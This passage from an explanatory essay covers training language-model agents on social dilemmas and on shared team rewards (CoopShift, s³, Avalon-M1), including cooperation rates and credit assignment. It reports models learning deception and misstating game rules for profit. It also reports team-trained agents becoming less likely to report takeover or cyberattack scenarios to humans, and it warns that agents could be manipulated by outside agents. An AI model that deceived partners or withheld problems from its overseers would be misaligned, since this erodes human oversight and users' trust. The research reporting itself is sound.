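Developers may also worry that selfishness learned in a game will spread to other tasks. In a study by He and colleagues, some of the deception a model learned in hidden-role games carried over to ordinary conversations. Piche and colleagues' models learned to misstate the rules of a game for profit, but the researchers tested them only within the games, so nobody knows how far the dishonesty would have spread.

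However, avoiding these games doesn't guarantee a cooperative model. In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of open models after pretraining, after imitation of chosen examples, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the players could see the last 40 rounds, the pretrained models cooperated about 54% of the time, the imitation-trained ones 13–16% and the fully trained ones 9–12%. The exact rate depended on the payoffs.

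It isn't clear that post-training made these models more selfish. The pretrained models' cooperation hardly changed with the payoffs in that game, and a rate of 54% could mean they were choosing almost at random. The fully trained models may simply have followed more closely the instruction to earn points. Post-trained models also cooperated less when they were shown more past rounds. Averaged over six games, going from two visible rounds to 40 reduced cooperation by about 8 percentage points in the imitation-trained models and 11 in the fully trained ones, but by only 1 in the pretrained ones.

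This effect varies greatly between models. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown one previous round, and in 25% when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time, however many rounds they were shown. A model that never defects may look good in a test, but other players can exploit it.

### Using the games as tests

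Social dilemmas are easier to use as tests than as training, because a test doesn't require a stable learning rule or commit the developer to treating the payoffs as a goal. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on four dilemmas and found that all six defected when the game was played once. They then kept the models the same and compared four ways of changing the rules to make cooperation worthwhile. The players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand the decision to a mediator whose plan was public, or sign contracts that made payments depend on what each player did.

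A contract can remove the dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator has to give that cooperator 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Even a selfish player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

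Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeating the game also led to cooperation, but this fell sharply when partners varied. The researchers chose this approach partly because training a model to be kind works only if its developer or user wants a kind model. Rules that make cooperation advantageous can also work with selfish agents. When the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common, cooperation under these rules increased.

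This is a good argument for better rules, but not every interaction can have them. A contract has to be enforceable, and somebody has to be able to check what each agent did. An agent also has to judge whether a proposed contract is good for its user, a skill that training could improve.

### The case for training on them

The case for training models on social dilemmas grows stronger as agents acting for different people begin to interact. A developer who trains a model only on single-agent tasks has no reason to expect it to notice when another agent is trying to exploit it, and GPT-OSS-120B failed to notice. Other people could train an agent to exploit any widely available model, and Piche and colleagues needed only one GPU for about 56 hours to train theirs.

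Training on social dilemmas could teach a model to offer cooperation, notice when a partner breaks an agreement, and resume cooperating when the partner does. Compute is not the main obstacle, at least for small models. A run of Advantage Alignment on Trust-and-Split took about 48 hours on one GPU, the same as ordinary multi-agent GRPO.

Developers would first need a reward that reflects whom the agent works for. It could be the user's own payoff, with penalties for lying and for harming people outside the deal. They could also let the agents make side payments. In the single round of Trust-and-Split, the user who values the coins more could take all ten and pay the other 20 points. The agents could cooperate in this way without betraying their users, who would earn 80 and 20 points instead of the 50 and 5 they get from greedy play.

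The training would also have to use many games with varied payoffs, and partners that include unfamiliar models and simple strategies as well as older copies of the model. Researchers could then test the model on different kinds of dilemmas, and with people, to see whether it had learned to reciprocate or only to recognise the training games. They would need to compare it with the same model given a good prompt and more time to reason, because a stronger model might already reject the claim that scissors beat rock without this training.

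## Training teams of language models on shared goals

Choosing a reward for a social dilemma is hard partly because the agents work for different people. If all the agents work for one user on one task, the developer can score the team's result and give every agent the same reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense. OpenAI and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, have disclosed some training of this general kind. Because this training has no opponent, it resembles RLVR more than self-play.

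### What OpenAI and Moonshot have disclosed

OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, Noam Brown said in a September 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, as reported by Understanding AI. He said teamwork had been difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone. Messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, he said, and they seemed to prefer working by themselves. This is unsurprising if a model has trained only on solo attempts, since it was never rewarded for reading a teammate's message.

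Brown said in 2025 that researchers relied too much on methods that needed a lot of human guidance and would not scale. At its developer conference that year, OpenAI still presented multi-agent systems as strict hierarchies designed in advance. By 2026, its agents were creating their own structures to suit the task.

OpenAI has not publicly reported how it scores these teams. The shared objectives that Brown mentioned could mean one reward for the whole team or separate rewards with a bonus for helping. It is also unclear how much of the models' training involves other agents.

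Moonshot took a more limited approach with its Kimi K2.5 system, in which an orchestrator divides a task and hands the parts to subagents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot trained the orchestrator and kept the subagents frozen. Moonshot's reasons were that training all the agents was unstable and that it was unclear which agent deserved credit for a result.

The orchestrator uses a frozen subagent like a search engine or any other tool, so training the orchestrator is still close to ordinary reinforcement learning. But the frozen subagents can't learn to ask for missing information or to write reports that are easier for the orchestrator to use.

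### One reward for the whole team

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest public account of training every member of a team. It starts with several copies of one model, without assigning a leader or any roles. Each model works on its own copy of the task and can't see the others' reasoning. Each has one tool for sending messages and another for reading them, and decides when to use them.

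The team's reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × tokens written / tokens allowed)

S is 1 if at least one agent submits the right answer and 0 otherwise. A successful team that uses half its allowance gets 0.875. A failed team gets 0 no matter how little it wrote, because giving it credit for brevity would reward it for giving up early.

Jha and colleagues score a team by its best result rather than by the sum or average of its agents' results. A sum would make success worth more to a team just because it had more agents. An average would reward each agent for its own correct answer, so the agents might solve the problem separately and then argue until they agreed.

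Eight teams attempt each problem independently, and the training program uses GRPO's formula to compare their rewards. Every token a team's members write, including those in their messages, gets that team's advantage. Suppose one agent tells its teammates that a corridor is a dead end, and one of them then skips the corridor and finds the exit. If most of the other teams fail, training makes that message more likely, even though its sender never reached the exit.

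An agent learns from a teammate's message only through what it does in response, because it is not trained to predict the text it receives.

### Why a shared reward avoids the social dilemma

Suppose agents A and B each hold one number, and the right answer requires both. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and each message subtracts 0.05, but only when the answer is right. If each agent's reward depends on its own answer and its own message, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

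| Separate rewards | B sends its number | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A sends its number | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 1 |
| A stays silent | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

A never gains by sending. If A sends with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected reward is q(1 − 0.05p), which falls at the rate 0.05q as p rises. Reinforcement learning therefore trains both A and B to stay silent, and then neither can answer.

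With a team reward, one right answer is enough, and both agents bear the cost of every message.

| Team reward | B sends its number | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A sends its number | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| A stays silent | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 0 |

This is a common-payoff game because A and B receive the same payoff in every cell. The expected reward now changes at the rate 0.95 − q as p rises, so A learns to send more often unless B already sends at least 95% of the time.

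The agents still have to coordinate, because they do best if exactly one of them sends its number and fail if each leaves it to the other. A shared reward doesn't stop copies from developing conventions that outsiders don't share. Jha and colleagues prevent one kind of convention by giving the agents new names in every attempt, drawn from 64, and listing each agent's teammates in a shuffled order. This works like the shuffled colours in other-play, since the agents can't learn to rely on a teammate with a particular name.

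### Credit for an agent that does nothing

If four agents share one reward and three do all the work, the fourth gets the same advantage as the rest. When the team succeeds, training reinforces whatever the fourth wrote before it stopped working. This is the credit assignment problem, which Moonshot avoided by training only the orchestrator.

Comparing several teams partly solves this problem. Suppose the fourth agent works in four of eight attempts and stays idle in the other four. Half of the teams succeed, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1.

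| Fourth agent | Successful teams | Failed teams | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Stays idle | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Training rewards the fourth agent's idleness in the one team that succeeded without its help, but discourages it overall. If its idleness made no difference to the result, the advantages would average zero.

This takes many attempts. Suppose teams succeed 50% of the time when the fourth agent works and 30% when it doesn't. If the attempts are split equally between the two cases, it takes about 90 before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If the agent's work adds only 2 percentage points, as it might in a much larger team, that number rises to nearly 10,000. Using the same model for every agent helps, because training on one agent's attempts changes how all of them behave.

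Jha and colleagues' reward favors brevity, so it can teach unneeded agents to write nothing. A successful team of four that uses half of its total allowance gets 0.875. If one agent writes nothing and the other three still succeed while writing as much as before, the reward rises to 0.906.

A developer could measure an agent's contribution more directly by running the task again without it. A team of four would need four extra runs for each attempt, and the measurements could still be misleading. If two agents both find the answer, removing either one doesn't change the result, so neither would get any credit.

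Zarov and colleagues found that training can work without measuring individual contributions. They also cite earlier research on cooperative agents, in which a standard algorithm using only the team's reward matched methods designed to assign credit to individual agents. Better credit assignment might still improve training.

Software has been another obstacle. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentJet* that most current training systems optimise only one policy at a time. Their system can train a team whose members run on different models, such as a large planner and a smaller model that carries out the plan. Researchers can use it to experiment with such teams, but the system itself is not evidence that teams work better.

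### Small teams with matched controls

Any comparison between a team and a single agent has to account for the extra computation. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a single attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of four independent attempts succeeds 34% of the time, and at least one of 16 succeeds 81% of the time, with no communication between them. A team is worth training only if it succeeds more often than these independent attempts.

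Jha and colleagues therefore trained solo agents with the same number of attempts and the same allowance per agent. They also trained teams without messaging, teams whose members were each rewarded for their own success, and teams that learned by imitating successful teams. The main training used teams of four and lasted 200 updates.

In one task, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team has to list all the numbers in order. Sorting the numbers is easy, but at least one agent has to receive them all without counting repeated messages twice. The task gets harder as the team grows. If each transfer of a number succeeds 95% of the time, a given agent collects all the numbers 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% of the time in a team of 16.

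In the other task, agents search for the exit from a branching set of corridors. Each agent explores its own copy of the same layout, so a message about a dead end can save the others from exploring it. One version has 391 rooms, and a complete search can take 780 moves, usually more than a model can make within its limit of 8,192 tokens. Any agent could find the exit by itself, so this task tests whether talking is better than searching separately.

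Teams of eight agents, twice as many as in training, solved more than 25 times as many number problems as the strongest alternative. No team can solve more than 100% of the problems, so the alternative must have solved fewer than 4%, which makes the ratio less impressive than it sounds. The result shows that the teams learned to exchange information reliably, which the other methods largely failed to teach, but not that teams are 25 times better at ordinary work.

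The results from the search task are more relevant to ordinary work than those from the number task. Communication cut repeated exploration by nearly half, and the teams beat independent attempts by up to 9.4 percentage points in success rate. Each condition had 32 test problems and six random seeds, so the largest lead is about 18 more successes in 192 attempts. The models were also very small, with 0.6 billion parameters for the number task and 1.7 billion for the search task.

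Individual rewards undermined cooperation and created what Jha and colleagues call a social dilemma. The agents could still communicate and learn together, so a lack of messaging tools can't explain the failure.

### Avalon-M1's organisations

Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning trained a much larger model, Avalon-M1-Mini, for more realistic work. It has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, choose their tools and dismiss them. The agents share files and communicate through a message board.

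Unlike Moonshot, the researchers trained every member. The chief executive and the specialists use the same parameters and differ only in their instructions and what they have read so far. All tokens share one advantage, based on the organisation's total reward. Training covered 147 environments, and some attempts lasted more than five hours. A time limit gave the agents a reason to work in parallel.

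On 16 tests that were not part of training, the average score across team sizes rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 steps. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work also rose, from 40% to 67%. The share of opening plans that divided the work by component fell from 71% to 36%, as more plans had separate agents for building, testing and reviewing.

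The trained model scored 39.0% on a test of advanced mathematical proofs when it worked with eight specialists, compared with 23.8% when it worked alone. The organisation did better than the model alone on 12 of the 16 tests, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. It didn't help on coding tests. The largest gains were on knowledge work that the agents could divide among themselves.

Much of the improvement came from writing more tokens. A single agent allowed to think for longer, using as many tokens as the whole organisation, achieved about four fifths of the gain. If the same share applied to the average gain of 3.6 points, teamwork would account for less than one point. Eight independent agents, with a selector choosing among their answers, scored about as well on average as the organisation.

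However, the organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the time a single agent needed, and just over half the time the eight independent agents needed. These times are calculated rather than measured, so they depend on assumptions about the hardware.

The comparison may also be unfair to single agents, because Avalon-M1-Mini trained in organisations and so had less training in working alone. Jha and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't compare the organisation with independent attempts by a model trained to work alone on the same budget.

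There is better evidence that models need training to work in teams at all. When the researchers put two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same kind of organisation, each scored lower on 12 of the 16 tests than it did alone. Nemotron 3 Super comes from the same pretrained model as Avalon-M1-Mini, so the difference between them probably comes from later training. This fits Brown's account of reasoning models that worked badly with others.

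### How much more agents add

The largest public example of teamwork among language models is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved it. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) reports that 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Each agent averaged about 41 tokens per second, and a single agent at that speed would need about a century to write as much.

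Brown told Patel that running multiple agents is a way to use more computation in parallel when people don't want to wait for one agent to finish. Multiple agents use computation less efficiently than a single agent, because none of them has all the context. He also said that there isn't yet good science on teams of this size.

He gave the underlying model most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because of the cost.

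Brown's 10% is a judgement, and it is not obvious how anyone could measure such a share. If a weaker model could not have solved the problem with any number of agents, and the stronger model could not have solved it alone in 88 hours, then both the stronger model and the team were necessary. The figure makes most sense as a warning against expecting a large team to make up for a weak model.

Anthropic's results also suggest limits to the benefit of adding agents. Understanding AI reports that in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

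The researcher Toby Ord describes such diminishing returns with a number λ, where N agents make progress about N^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, doubling the team doubles its speed. He estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This range is similar to economists' estimates for human teams.

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 |
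|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 630 times |

By this estimate, 100 agents finish 10 to 25 times faster than one but use 4 to 10 times as much computation. The figures for 10,000 agents depend on the same pattern continuing at that size, which is uncertain.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly help to solve problems sooner, while the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Solving problems sooner is less valuable if some remain out of reach however many agents work on them. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like.

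In contrast, a study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, published in September 2026, found that teams scored higher than single agents on some tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, according to Understanding AI. A team also completed one task that no single agent did. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. One possible reason is that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, while a team can divide the material among several agents. But the study covered only a few examples, and one task that a single agent failed to finish is weak evidence for a general advantage.

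This evidence favours strengthening the individual model before training teams. Each team attempt also takes more computation than a solo attempt, so team training leaves less computation for solo tasks. But users who need an answer within an hour may gain a lot from a team that works well together, and a model trained only by itself may perform worse in a team than alone. Team training is therefore a sensible addition to RLVR, even if most of a model's ability comes from elsewhere.

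### Cooperating with the wrong partners

In team training, the other agents are usually copies of the same model with the same goal. Their messages may contain mistakes, but they have no reason to deceive. An agent that trusts every message will therefore do well, and the reward does not train it to check who sent them. Outside training, a competitor's agent could send a message that a website has already been searched so that other agents skip it.

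Understanding AI raises the worry that agents trained to collaborate might be tricked into working against their own users when they meet unfamiliar agents on the internet, or that groups of agents might talk each other into goals that none of their users wanted. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can also cooperate well on something their developer never intended.

Zarov and colleagues looked for related changes in Avalon-M1-Mini. In simulated organisations, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, and this did not change during training. No agent joined a cyberattack or took control from humans, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But in two of the three scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack, the agents became less likely to report the problem to humans. In the third, about whistleblowing, reporting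 fell partway through training and then recovered.

The researchers call this "organisational insularity". They suspect that it developed because training never rewarded the agents for telling anyone outside the organisation, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. A model trained alone on the same tasks might also have become less likely to report, and comparing it with the agents trained as a team would show how much the shared reward contributed. The model is also well behind the frontier, so stronger models may change by a different amount.

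Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting to humans. That reward would need a penalty for false alarms, or the agents could earn it by reporting everything. Developers could address misplaced trust by adding honest and deceptive outsiders to the training environment and scoring the team on whether it still completes the user's task. The deceptive outsiders could be fixed programs at first. If they also learned from their successes, the team would be training against an opponent as well as with teammates.
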